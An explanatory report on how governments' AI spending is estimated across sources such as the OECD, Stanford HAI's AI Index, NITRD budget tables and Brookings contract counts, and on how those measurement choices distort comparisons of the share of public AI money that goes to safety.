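# How Governments' AI Spending Is Measured, and What That Does to Safety Comparisons

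## What counts as public AI investment

Public AI investment is the money governments put into artificial intelligence, including grants to university researchers, contracts for software, supercomputers, the pay of civil servants who build or run AI systems, subsidies to chip factories and shares in companies. Official statistics do not yet report it separately, so anyone who wants a total has to compile one. The international rules for national accounts first named AI as an asset in 2025, and the first national estimates under those rules may not appear until 2029 or 2030.

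Estimates of public AI investment can differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission, puts public AI investment in the European Union at about €69 billion for 2023. The public AI contracts for the same year in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, add up to about $0.7 billion, even with the United Kingdom included.

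A gap of that size matters to anyone who asks what part of public AI money goes to making AI safe. The answer is a fraction, the safety share:

safety share = public AI safety spending ÷ public AI investment

The safety share of AI spending depends on which total is used as the denominator. If European governments had spent €50 million on AI safety in 2023 (an invented figure), that would be 0.07 percent of €69 billion but about 8 percent of the contract total.

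Another flaw in the second percentage is that its numerator can include money that its denominator leaves out. Stanford HAI's European total excludes grants because European countries do not publish them systematically, so a grant for safety research would count only in the numerator. With a narrow enough denominator, the "share" could exceed 100 percent.

### Activities and public bodies

Many estimates count only research and development (R&D), which has a settled definition. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for R&D statistics, defines it as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. The White House budget office uses nearly the same words. To count as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic (meaning planned and budgeted), and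 transferable or reproducible by others. R&D divides into basic research, which has no particular use in view, applied research, which has a practical aim, and experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products and processes.

A university team that studies why large neural networks learn so well is doing basic research. A team that looks for a way to make them read tumour scans is doing applied research, and one that builds and tests a prototype whose performance nobody can predict is doing experimental development. A health ministry that buys the finished scan-reading software is doing none of these, because the definition excludes merely using or customising available knowledge. Much government spending on AI is of this last kind.

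Safety work also includes both R&D and other activities. Under the OECD's rules, a study of a new way to measure temperature is R&D, but routine blood tests are not. By the same logic, a government institute that invents a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models is doing R&D, while one that runs an established test on each new model probably isn't. Anyone who divides safety spending by R&D spending should therefore check whether the safety spending also meets the OECD's five criteria for R&D.

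When a government buys equipment for research, the OECD counts the purchase and later the running costs, but leaves out depreciation because that would count the equipment twice. According to the manual, such purchases are uneven from year to year, and a single supercomputer can make spending jump for one year. If an agency buys a product that was developed through research, the OECD counts only the research part, and only if the budget lists it separately. It excludes tax relief for companies' research.

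Fonteneau and colleagues use a much broader definition. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that yields benefits only when organisations also spend on skills, data, computers and reorganisation, so they count all of these. The estimated pay of IT specialists makes up about 70 percent of their public total. This total is a defensible measure of what a society devotes to AI, but dividing safety spending by it mostly compares that spending with public-sector pay, while dividing by R&D spending compares safety research with other research.

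Analysts must also decide whose money counts as public. National government spending clearly does. Regions and cities often have their own AI programmes, and an analyst who includes them must subtract any money passed down from the central government to avoid counting it twice. Military spending is harder to see and can far exceed all other public AI spending. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study of US contracts, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that the Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion that federal AI contracts could eventually be worth.

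There is no clear way to classify state-owned companies. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, written at a research institute that advises the US government, concluded that nobody can determine what fraction of a Chinese state-owned firm's research budget is really government money. They treated such firms as businesses and asked anyone who picks another fraction to justify it. Fonteneau and colleagues classify by industry instead of ownership. They count public administration and defence, education, and health as public and the rest of the economy as private, so a private hospital counts as public and a state-owned railway as private.

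### Stages of public money

Public money passes through several stages, and a figure taken at one stage can differ greatly from a figure taken at another. The OECD's manual lists seven: the first forecasts, the ministries' requests, the proposal to parliament, the initial vote, the final vote, the binding commitments, and the payments. In the US, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a law first gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to commit funds. The agency then incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment such as a signed contract. An outlay follows when the money leaves the government's account.

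Two other kinds of figure are reported outside this sequence. An announcement may cover many years and not be binding. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend over the life of a contract. The table below follows a hypothetical five-year AI programme through its first year, when €2 million goes to safety.

| Figure | What it records | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The five-year sum in the minister's speech | €500 million | 0.4% |
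| Appropriation | What parliament votes for the first year | €90 million | 2.2% |
| Contract ceiling | The most that contracts signed in the first year could ever cost | €300 million | 0.7% |
| Obligation | Binding commitments made in the first year | €60 million | 3.3% |
| Outlay | Cash paid in the first year | €20 million | 10% |

Every row describes the same programme. Real gaps can be larger. Denford and colleagues found $7.2 billion in obligations under contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, so the ceiling was almost thirteen times the commitment. European procurement records usually give ceilings, often without the contract's length, while US records show each obligation as it is made. Stanford HAI therefore reports its European and American totals separately.

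The OECD recommends basing R&D budget statistics on the amounts parliaments appropriate, first the initial figure and later the final one, rather than on obligations or payments. Appropriations are available early and show what a government intends to spend, but they can overstate actual spending because agencies sometimes leave appropriated money unspent. No stage is correct for every purpose, but a safety share should use the same stage for both safety spending and total AI spending. Dividing safety money already paid out by a multi-year AI pledge understates the share.

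Figures labelled with the same year can also cover different periods. The US federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so "2023" in a budget table and "2023" in national accounts overlap by only nine months. Some totals cover several years. Denford and colleagues present their latest figures as those for 2026, but the underlying contracts date from September 2023 to March 2026. Stanford HAI's headline totals accumulate from 2013, and the $0.7 billion for 2023 is the difference between two of them. Exchange rates and inflation add a smaller distortion. Converting yuan to dollars at the market exchange rate gives a lower figure than converting by what the money buys in China, where researchers' wages are lower. Over a decade, inflation alone makes later spending look bigger.

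One often-repeated comparison got nearly all of these points wrong. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and commentators compared it with US federal spending on AI research. The US figure was actual annual spending on R&D by the central government. Colvin and colleagues objected that the Tianjin figure did not appear to be annual, focused on R&D, from the central government, or an actual outlay.

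### Loans and equity stakes

Governments also support AI through loans and share purchases, where they expect to get their money back. Counting a loan in full, as if it were a grant, overstates what the taxpayer gives up. The alternative is to count only the subsidy equivalent, which is the part of a loan or share purchase that amounts to a gift compared with market terms.

A government might lend a chip company €100 million for one year at 2 percent interest when a bank would have charged 8 percent. The company will owe €102 million at the end of the year, which is worth €94.4 million today at the bank's rate (102 ÷ 1.08). The subsidy equivalent is the difference between the €100 million lent and that value, or €5.6 million. An estimate that records the loan at face value counts the full €100 million, about 18 times as much.

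Statistical practice tends to use the smaller number. The OECD counts only the part of a research loan that the government does not expect to get back. US budget rules are similar. According to the congressional audit office, GAO (2005), budget authority includes the subsidy cost of loans and guarantees but not the full debt that the government guarantees. The estimated subsidy also depends on how future repayments are valued. US law requires agencies to discount them at the interest rate on government bonds. The CBO notes that market prices, which include a charge for the risk that borrowers default when the economy is weak, generally give a higher cost.

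Equity is the hardest case. The OECD excludes share purchases from R&D budgets because the government receives an asset of value in return. If the state pays what a private investor would have paid, the subsidy equivalent is zero. But a state that buys into hundreds of AI firms has directed capital towards AI, whether or not it overpaid. Analysts should use the subsidy equivalent to measure the cost to the public and the full stake to measure how much capital the state has directed, and they should report the two figures in separate columns.

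### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

Once analysts have decided what spending to count, they can identify the AI portion in two ways. A bottom-up estimate adds up individual grants, contracts or projects that carry an AI label. For example, an analyst might search a research council's records for "artificial intelligence", find 40 grants worth €18 million in total, and add a €6 million health ministry contract. The estimate would be €24 million, and a sceptic could check every item in it.

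Identifying AI spending by its label can both miss AI work and overstate its value. Denford and colleagues search contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A search of this kind misses a €1 million grant whose description mentions only neural networks, but counts the full value of a €5 million hospital contract in which AI schedules the cleaning. Colvin and colleagues count any programme labelled as AI, unless its documents also promise money for robotics, chips or big data and the split can't be determined. For the United States, Stanford HAI counts only the money obligated after AI first appears in an award, so that an old contract with a late AI component does not inflate the totals for earlier years.

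A top-down estimate multiplies a broad spending figure by an assumed AI share, known as an AI intensity coefficient. Suppose a government spends €2 billion a year on all research, and 3 percent of the country's patents concern AI. The estimate of public AI research is then €60 million. This method works for countries that publish no project records, and it includes AI work that nobody labelled as AI.

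The estimate depends on the coefficient. If the same analyst uses scientific publications instead of patents, and 14 percent of those concern AI, the estimate rises to €280 million even though actual spending is unchanged. Those two percentages are close to the averages that Fonteneau and colleagues report for EU countries, and for R&D they use the midpoint between the two. They assume that money divides between AI and other subjects in the same proportion as patents or papers do. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, which they use because detailed records of AI spending do not exist.

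The two methods produce different errors, so combining them in one fraction can bias the result. If the numerator is a list of named safety grants and the denominator is a top-down total, the safety share will tend to come out too low, because the list may miss some safety grants while the total includes an allowance for AI work that nobody has identified.

### Private totals in national rankings

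The best-known rankings of countries by AI investment measure private money, meaning venture capital and similar financing for AI companies. In Stanford HAI's ranking for 2025, the United States comes first with $285.9 billion, followed by China with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom with $5.9 billion. Stanford HAI labels these figures as private investment, but the label can easily get dropped when people repeat them as what "America" or "China" invests. In the same report, US federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI total about $5.9 billion in 2024. Dividing federal safety spending by the private figure instead would make safety's share of federal AI spending look nearly fifty times too small.

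Totals that combine public and private investment carry the same risk. The €69 billion for the EU is the public part of an estimate of €257 billion, and the other 73 percent is private. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, a post about the estimate, compares the larger number with the EU's target of €20 billion of AI investment a year by 2030 and says Europe had largely met the target in 2023. The estimate is nearly thirteen times the target, seven years early, which probably reflects the breadth of the new definition more than a surge in investment.

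Private figures are also misleading for China because they omit guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured industries. Stanford HAI cautions that its private investment figures, which show the US leading China 23 to 1, likely understate how much capital China directs to AI.

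## Agency budgets and lists of funded research projects

Research is the most clearly defined part of public AI investment. Analysts total it either by adding up the AI budgets that agencies report or by searching the descriptions of funded projects for AI-related words. The two methods can give widely different totals, because much of the research that involves AI is mainly about something else, such as heart disease or crop yields, and someone has to decide how much of it to count.

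### What US agencies report

US agencies that fund computing research send their budget figures every year to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which grew out of a 1991 law on supercomputing. The White House publishes the results as a supplement to the president's budget. The newest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), published in May.

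The tables divide computing research into twelve categories, one of which is AI. For 2025, nineteen departments and agencies have an entry under AI, from the National Science Foundation (NSF) with $549 million to the National Archives with $0.2 million. This category, which NITRD calls core AI, covers research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision, machine learning, and chips designed for neural networks. Robotics, large-scale data analysis and cybersecurity have their own categories.

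Those other categories also contain some AI work, so agencies report how much of each one supports AI. NITRD calls the total of these parts the AI crosscut. If an agency puts $100 million into robotics and a quarter of it advances AI, $25 million counts toward the crosscut, while the main tables still show the full $100 million under robotics. The total for AI research is the core plus the crosscut.

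| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total | What the figure records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,237m | $1,674m | $3,911m | Final budget authority |
| 2025 | $2,357m | $1,834m | $4,191m | Estimate from enacted appropriations |
| 2026 | $1,834m | $989m | $2,823m | President's request |

The 2025 total is about 2 percent of all federal R&D that year, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $192.2 billion.

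The apparent fall of a third in 2026 comes from comparing that year's request with money Congress had already granted. The 2026 request is 15 percent below the 2025 request of $3,316 million. According to the supplement, final budgets in high-priority fields tend to exceed requests because agencies end up funding more proposals. It also attributes part of the decline to the administration's search for savings.

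More than half of the 2025 total comes from two agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF:

| Agency, fiscal year 2025 | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $289m | $976m | $1,265m |
| NSF | $549m | $341m | $890m |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear weapons agency | $401m | $159m | $560m |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | $430m | $101m | $531m |
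| DARPA, the military's advanced research agency | $324m | none | $324m |
| All others | $364m | $258m | $622m |

NIH comes first only because of the crosscut. In core AI alone it ranks fifth, behind even DARPA.

### How firm the official figures are

The total for a single year can change considerably between editions. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) gave $3,013 million for AI research in 2024, including supplemental funds. The 2026 edition gives $3,911 million for the same year, 30 percent more. The total for all computing research rose by only 6 percent between the two editions, so most of the increase must come from agencies either shifting their budgets towards AI or changing what they classified as AI.

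Reclassification explains much of the increase in NIH's reported AI spending. In the 2024 edition of the crosscut, NIH attributed 30.5 percent of its spending on large-scale data research to AI in each of the three years shown. In the 2026 edition, it attributed 40.3 percent in each year. These constant shares suggest that NIH multiplies the category by a fixed percentage instead of adding up projects. Raising the percentage added about $130 million to the AI total for 2024 without any new research. NIH's figure, the largest single item in the crosscut, is therefore probably a top-down estimate, even though it appears in a table of agency budgets.

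Comparisons over time also have to allow for a change in how the series treats defence. Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget news service, reported that the first AI total, a request of $973.5 million for 2020, covered only civilian agencies because defence agencies did not release details of their AI budgets. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, put defence spending on AI at nearly $1 billion. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* gives a request of $1.5 billion for 2021, again for civilian agencies only. Later tables include DARPA and the armed services, although NITRD still describes the series as "nondefense". Removing the Defense Department from the 2025 total leaves about $3.3 billion, which is the figure to compare with the early ones.

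The NITRD budget tables still cover defence only partially. The National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, take part in NITRD but have no row in the tables. The tables cover only research, so they also leave out purchases of finished AI systems. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024), a market analysis for government contractors, found $21 billion of AI-related research and procurement in the 2025 defence budget request. That is some thirty times the total of defence agencies' AI requests in the NITRD tables for that year, which is about $0.7 billion. Deltek's figure is larger partly because it includes procurement and probably also because it counts whole programmes in which AI is only one component.

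The NITRD total already includes some safety research. The 2026 edition lists work on making AI systems more interpretable, controllable and steerable among the aims of core AI, but gives no amount for it. The 2024 edition's notes on budget changes mention a few relevant items, including a requested increase of $30 million for the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, to build computing facilities for testing whether AI systems pose new dangers, and the end of a DARPA programme on defending AI against deception. To calculate safety's share of the NITRD total, an analyst has to add up spending on individual programmes like these.

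Figures comparable to the American ones are also hard to find abroad. The OECD's statistics on government R&D budgets sort spending by purpose, such as defence, energy or health, and AI research serves all of these. The EU's budget spreads AI money over many programmes, so Open Future (2026), a European policy organisation, had to trace it through the budget headings. Countries may define AI differently in their budgets, so a ranking based on those budgets could compare different kinds of spending. The OECD tried to avoid this problem by applying one definition to the project records of several countries.

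### The OECD's search of project descriptions

Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, presented the first results of Fundstat, an OECD system for analysing publicly funded research project by project. They used 13 databases from eight countries and the European Commission:

| Funder's location | Databases |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Research Council |
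| Canada | Health research institutes; natural sciences and engineering council |
| France | National Research Agency |
| Japan | Medical research agency; general science grants |
| Netherlands | Dutch Research Council |
| Spain | National research plan |
| United Kingdom | Research councils; Innovate UK |
| United States | NIH; NSF |
| European Union | The Commission's research programmes |

The OECD post *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes how the team built its list of search terms. They first merged two existing lists, one from the subject headings NIH uses to index medical literature and one from an earlier research paper. They then used word2vec, a program that assigns similar strings of numbers to words used in similar contexts, and searched AI journals for words whose numbers closely matched those of terms already on the list. After removing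 the most ambiguous candidates, they repeated the search in the funders' project descriptions, which may use different vocabulary from journal articles.

The final list has two parts. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", clearly refer to AI. Non-core terms can mean something else. "Neural network", for example, can refer to a network of cells in a brain. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. The phrase "neural network" alone would not qualify a study of fruit fly brains, but "machine learning" would.

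Some funding agencies' databases are not public. The OECD can still cover them if the agencies agree to run its search code themselves and return only the results.

Funding for projects that met the rule rose about seventeenfold, from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of that rise comes from gaps in the early data. In the nine databases with a long common record, funding rose roughly fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that the figures are in current prices, so they also include inflation. The total dipped in 2006 and 2007, when EU funding fell, and again in 2014, when NIH funding fell. EU funding doubled in 2019.

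The combined AI-related funding of two American agencies, NIH and the NSF, grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank that summarised the study. AI's share of all NSF funding rose from 1.1 percent to 14.5 percent. The two agencies account for more than three-quarters of the AI funding the OECD found over the whole period, although by 2019 the EU's research programmes had become the largest single source.

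The series stops three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the OECD does not seem to have extended it. Later Fundstat papers covered other subjects. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) studied pandemic research, and *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (November 2025) sorted projects by the UN's development goals. The OECD used patent and publication shares instead of project searches for its recent estimate of AI investment. Updating the 2021 study would require revising its term list first, because the list could miss projects described only as work on "foundation models", a phrase that became common after the study came out.

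### Research that uses AI and research on AI

Fundstat's definition of AI-related research covers both projects that develop AI and projects that use existing AI tools for discoveries in another field. The distinction matters most in medicine. Suppose a health agency awards $10 million for a study of heart failure in which a tenth of the work uses machine learning to read scans. If the abstract mentions machine learning, the project is tagged as AI-related. A project is either tagged or not, so adding up the budgets of tagged projects counts the full $10 million. The OECD's post describes no step for splitting a budget.

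In the NITRD tables, the agency would place this grant in another category, such as large-scale data analysis, and report $1 million of it in the AI crosscut and none in core AI. One grant can therefore add $10 million, $1 million or nothing to a national total.

To see how this affects the safety share, suppose the agency funds ten such heart studies and also spends $20 million on research about AI itself, including $2 million for safety.

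| What the total includes | Heart studies | Research on AI | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tagged project in full | $100m | $20m | $120m | 1.7% |
| Only the AI part of each project | $10m | $20m | $30m | 6.7% |
| Only projects mainly about AI | $0 | $20m | $20m | 10% |

The first row is a poor denominator for safety research because three-quarters of its total pays for cardiology that has nothing to do with AI, but anyone with the abstracts and the term list can repeat the count. The second row is closer to what most people mean by AI research, but somebody has to judge how much of each project is AI, and NIH's revised percentages show how much that judgement can change a total. The third row avoids that judgement for mixed projects but leaves out the real AI work inside them, as when a medical team has to invent a new learning method to read its scans.

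Applied projects make up a large part of the AI projects in Fundstat. The OECD's researchers sorted the AI projects into 21 topics using a statistical technique that groups documents by the words they share. In six of the 13 databases, the most common projects concerned AI techniques or fields such as computer vision. In the others, they tended to be applications, in medicine or elsewhere. The researchers counted projects, so their results don't show how funding was divided among the topics.

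The choice of definition probably explains much of the mismatch between the two American sources. Fundstat shows $1.6 billion of AI-related funding at NIH and the NSF in 2019. The first NITRD total, which covered all civilian agencies, was a request of less than $1 billion for 2020. A request tends to be lower than the final budget, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the total for all civilian agencies was lower than the figure for two of them.

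Analysts should count safety spending by the same rule they use for AI spending. They should count the full budget of a project with a small safety component only if they also count the full budgets of AI projects. Word searches can also miss safety work. For example, a philosopher's grant on how people can keep control of autonomous machines might contain none of the search terms.

### Research that the lists leave out

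A list of funded projects covers only the money that governments award project by project. Many governments also give universities block grants, known in the statistics as general university funds, and let the universities decide how to spend them. If a university pays a machine learning professor from its block grant, that salary doesn't appear in any project database. The salaries that government laboratories pay their own staff can also be missing, which is a particular problem for counting safety research done inside public institutes.

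Military and secret research is largely missing too. None of the 13 Fundstat databases belongs to a defence agency, so the American figures leave out DARPA. They also leave out the Energy Department. In the newer NITRD tables, agencies other than NIH and the NSF account for almost half of federal AI research, so a search of only those two agencies' databases would miss roughly that share.

These gaps may be growing. Government R&D budgets in OECD countries fell by 4.1 percent after inflation in 2024, according to OECD (2026), but general university funds rose by 2.1 percent and defence research by 1.2 percent. Defence research budgets grew by 11.5 percent in the EU and 17.9 percent in Japan. If AI research followed the same pattern, project databases would now cover a smaller share of it than in 2019.

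The study also has no database from Germany, South Korea or China, so its total covers only 13 funders. Dividing safety funding by that total as if it were worldwide AI research funding would make the safety share look too high.

Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg, in *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, describe the usual US totals as "merely the best available estimates" and propose tracking researchers instead of searching for keywords. They matched university grant records with the names of speakers at major AI conferences and found 3,143 lead researchers on NSF grants, whose projects linked them to more than 46,000 students, staff and colleagues. This method can find AI researchers whose abstracts never mention AI. But the records cover only about 41 percent of federal research spending at universities, and a speaker at an AI conference may also hold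 grants for unrelated work.

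## Records of government contracts and grants

Records of contracts and grants cover both the research governments fund, such as a university's work on machine vision, and what they buy, such as finished software from a company. They can therefore give a wider total than research budgets do. Project databases also show funded research, but they leave out most of what governments buy.

US agencies pay outside organisations in three main ways. A grant supports work that the recipient has proposed, usually research. A contract buys goods or services for the government's own use. An Other Transaction Agreement (OTA) is a deal outside the normal purchasing rules, which agencies use mostly for research and prototypes. Stanford HAI's AI Index adds up all three for the United States but has data only on contracts for Europe.

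### How the AI Index finds AI awards

According to the method appendix of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the American contracts and OTAs come from the Federal Procurement Data System, where agencies log what they buy, and the grants come from USAspending, the government's public website of awards. The European contracts come from Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's official journal of public purchasing, and from several British registers. EU law requires a notice in the journal only for purchases above certain values. Some countries also publish notices for smaller purchases, so a country can look like a bigger buyer of AI because it publishes more.

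Awards carry no official AI label, so the team identifies AI-related ones from their descriptions. It machine-translates the European notices into English, then searches every description for terms from an AI dictionary. The dictionary includes the core terms from the OECD's search of research projects and adds similar terms by the same method. Two language models then score how likely each match is to concern AI. Staff read every match that scores below 20 percent and every high-value tender, whatever its score. The other matches count as AI-related without a human check. Reading the large tenders is sensible because one false match worth $100 million would outweigh hundreds of typical contracts.

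The team must then decide how much of each American award to count. Until the 2025 edition, it counted an award's whole history if even one transaction mentioned AI. Suppose the Army signed a $50 million logistics contract in 2015 and added a $2 million AI module in 2023. The old rule counted $52 million, most of it in 2015. The new rule counts the $2 million in 2023 and whatever the Army obligates later. It also ignores cancelled commitments that agencies record in the first year after the AI match, because these can relate to older work and would distort the trend.

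The underlying records have gaps. Stanford HAI notes that congressional auditors found that 49 agencies, with more than $5 billion in outlays in fiscal year 2022, had not reported to USAspending. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 26.8 percent of the matched tenders had no dollar value. The US figures also cover only the federal government, so they leave out purchases by states such as Massachusetts, which set aside $25 million in 2024 to bring AI into its own operations.

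### Results for the United States

Grants make up more than three-quarters of the US total:

| | Grants | Contracts | OTAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–24 | $15.88bn | $3.91bn | $0.65bn | $20.44bn |
| 2024 alone | $5.05bn | $0.69bn | $0.12bn | $5.86bn |
| Number of awards, 2013–24 | 22,364 | 3,347 | 185 | 25,896 |
| Median award | $304,000 | $150,000 | $1.0m | |

The agencies that lead in contracts differ from those that lead in grants. In 2024 the Defense Department accounted for 74 percent of the money in contracts and OTAs, followed by the Treasury with 7 percent and Veterans Affairs with 5 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, gave 42 percent of the grant money, the NSF 38 percent and Defense only 2 percent. Across all three kinds of award, HHS accounts for about 36 percent of the 2024 total, the NSF for 32 percent and Defense for 12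 percent. Counting only contracts would therefore make federal AI spending look mostly military, even though most of the total is for medical and scientific research.

Not all of the grant money goes to research on AI itself. The 2025 edition of the index gives three examples of funded projects: better interpretation of X-ray images of blood vessels, drones that monitor soil, and tools for interpretable machine learning. Only the third is close to safety research, and the index has no separate figure for such work.

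### How the totals changed between editions

The new counting rule cut the US total for 2013–23 by 42 percent:

| Period | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–22 | $19.7bn | $9.7bn | −51% |
| 2023 | $5.3bn | $4.9bn | −8% |
| 2013–23 | $25.0bn | $14.6bn | −42% |

The total fell even though the 2026 edition adds OTAs as a separate item, and the figures for the earlier years fell the most. Dividing the same safety spending by each edition's eleven-year total gives a share about 70 percent higher with the newer edition.

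The revision also makes growth look steeper. The 2025 edition shows grants growing about nineteenfold between 2013 and 2023, while the 2026 edition shows the total for all awards growing roughly sixtyfold. But the new rule can miss early AI work. If a team worked on neural networks from 2014 but its award first contained a term from the dictionary in 2021, the rule leaves out seven years of that work. The totals for recent years are therefore more reliable than the long-run trend, and safety's share should be calculated for a recent year.

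### European contracts

Stanford HAI finds $3.7 billion in AI contracts across European countries from 2013 to 2024. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. About a third of the total is from 2024, when the UK committed $454 million and Germany $207 million.

These sums are mostly ceilings because many European governments buy through framework agreements, which fix terms and a maximum budget for later orders, or dynamic purchasing systems, which are open lists of approved suppliers. If a health service signed a four-year framework worth up to €40 million but ordered only €6 million of software, the tender notice would still show €40 million.

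The 2025 edition nevertheless plotted European and American contracts on one chart and concluded that Europe was closing the gap. The newer figures would put Europe ahead in 2024, with about $1.25 billion in contracts against $0.81 billion in American contracts and OTAs. But that would compare ceilings with obligations, so the 2026 edition reports the two regions separately.

Ceilings also make the European series erratic. It jumps to about $0.73 billion in 2021, falls to $0.40 billion in 2022 and rises to $0.68 billion in 2023. Revisions between editions can also be large. The 2025 edition gave $568 million for the UK up to 2023, while the 2026 edition implies about $1.14 billion for the same period. The new rule for US transactions cannot explain this increase. The 2025 edition also adjusted amounts for differences in price levels, which the 2026 appendix doesn't mention, but that adjustment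 is too small to double the total. A few large frameworks that the team had previously missed or valued differently might explain the increase.

The missing European grants are unlikely to be small, since grants make up 78 percent of the US total for 2013–24 and the EU was the largest funder in the OECD's project search by 2019. The European figure mainly covers what public bodies buy. In 2024, 63 percent of it came from general government bodies and about 14 percent each from health and education. Defence accounted for less than 1 percent in 2023, compared with 75 percent of American contracts, but governments may keep many sensitive defence purchases out of public journals.

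### The Brookings count of US contracts

Brookings researchers have counted US federal AI contracts three times, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Their keyword search is simpler than Stanford HAI's method, and they leave out grants. The second count is the source of an often-quoted figure of $4.6 billion. In it, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, reported two measures:

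| | First count | Second count | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money obligated | $261m | $675m | about 160% |
| Potential value of the contracts | $355m | $4,561m | almost 1,200% |

The $4.6 billion is a sum of contract ceilings. Almost all of the increase came from 251 new contracts, 226 with ceilings of $15 million and 25 with ceilings of $30 million. Those ceilings add up to $4.14 billion, or 91 percent of the total, and agencies had not yet obligated any money under the contracts. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set up the contracts at the highest value they were allowed to sign for and planned to fill them later.

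Defense Department figures show the same contrast. According to TIME, the department's commitments nearly tripled, from $190 million to $557 million, while the potential value of its contracts rose sixteenfold.

It would also be wrong to call the $4.6 billion research spending, although the study describes the increase as a sign of "a new imperative in government AI R&D". The largest part of the new potential value, $2.2 billion, was in the industry category for information, which includes software publishing. Another $1.9 billion was in professional, scientific and technical services, which covers consulting and engineering as well as research.

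The growth rates should also be read with caution. The study lists 657 contracts for the Defense Department, but only 489 contracts across the whole government were new, so some of its figures must be running totals. It also describes the new contracts as covering one year, whereas Denford and colleagues later dated them from January 2022 to September 2023.

GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors, shows much slower growth. It found that AI contract obligations grew only 6 percent over the three fiscal years and totaled $5.6 billion. Stanford HAI's contracts and OTAs for calendar years 2022 to 2024 total about $2.3 billion, less than half as much.

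### What China's government buys

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts all Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. The paper is a study of state investment funds, and the figure appears in a footnote without a year, a source or a method. Readers can't tell whether it covers only software or also the cameras and servers that come with a surveillance system. It can serve as a rough indication of scale, but nobody could check a safety share calculated from it.

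Military purchases are better documented. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has studied the purchasing notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and published the raw contract data behind its first study. For that study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected notices that military units and state-owned defence companies had published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. They narrowed them down in steps:

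| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All purchasing notices | 66,207 |
| Awards of equipment contracts, including software | 21,086 |
| Awards that were not classified | 18,354 |
| Awards whose title contained one of 14 search terms | 523 |
| Awards left after removing false matches | 343 |
| Awards that also stated a price | 205 |

The search terms were broad. "Learning", for example, brought up contracts for military education as well as machine learning, so the researchers removed 180 irrelevant awards by hand. They still kept most contracts for "intelligent" equipment, a word that Chinese suppliers use loosely. The contracts with a price averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total.

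The researchers estimated annual spending from the military budget. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and in 2017, the last year with a breakdown, 41 percent went to equipment. Applying that share to 2021 gives about $86 billion for equipment. AI-related awards made up 1.9 percent of the unclassified awards, and that share of $86 billion is about $1.6 billion a year.

The result is a top-down estimate whose AI intensity coefficient measures AI's share of contracts, not of money. A $240,000 software order counts as much in the 1.9 percent as an order for a combat drone. The $86 billion also covers ships and aircraft, which rarely appear in public notices. Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because it excludes secret programmes and research, but it is a floor only if AI's share of the money is at least as large as its share of the contracts.

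The coefficient also depends on which buyers are counted. Only 3,726 of the 18,354 awards came from the PLA's service branches, such as the navy and air force. Most of the others came from state-owned defence companies and research institutes. Among the service branches, about 5 percent of awards concerned AI. Using that share instead of 1.9 percent would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion.

A newer CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), counts only published prices. It used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related PLA awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards that stated a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $270 million a year. The data exclude part of early 2023 and all classified contracts.

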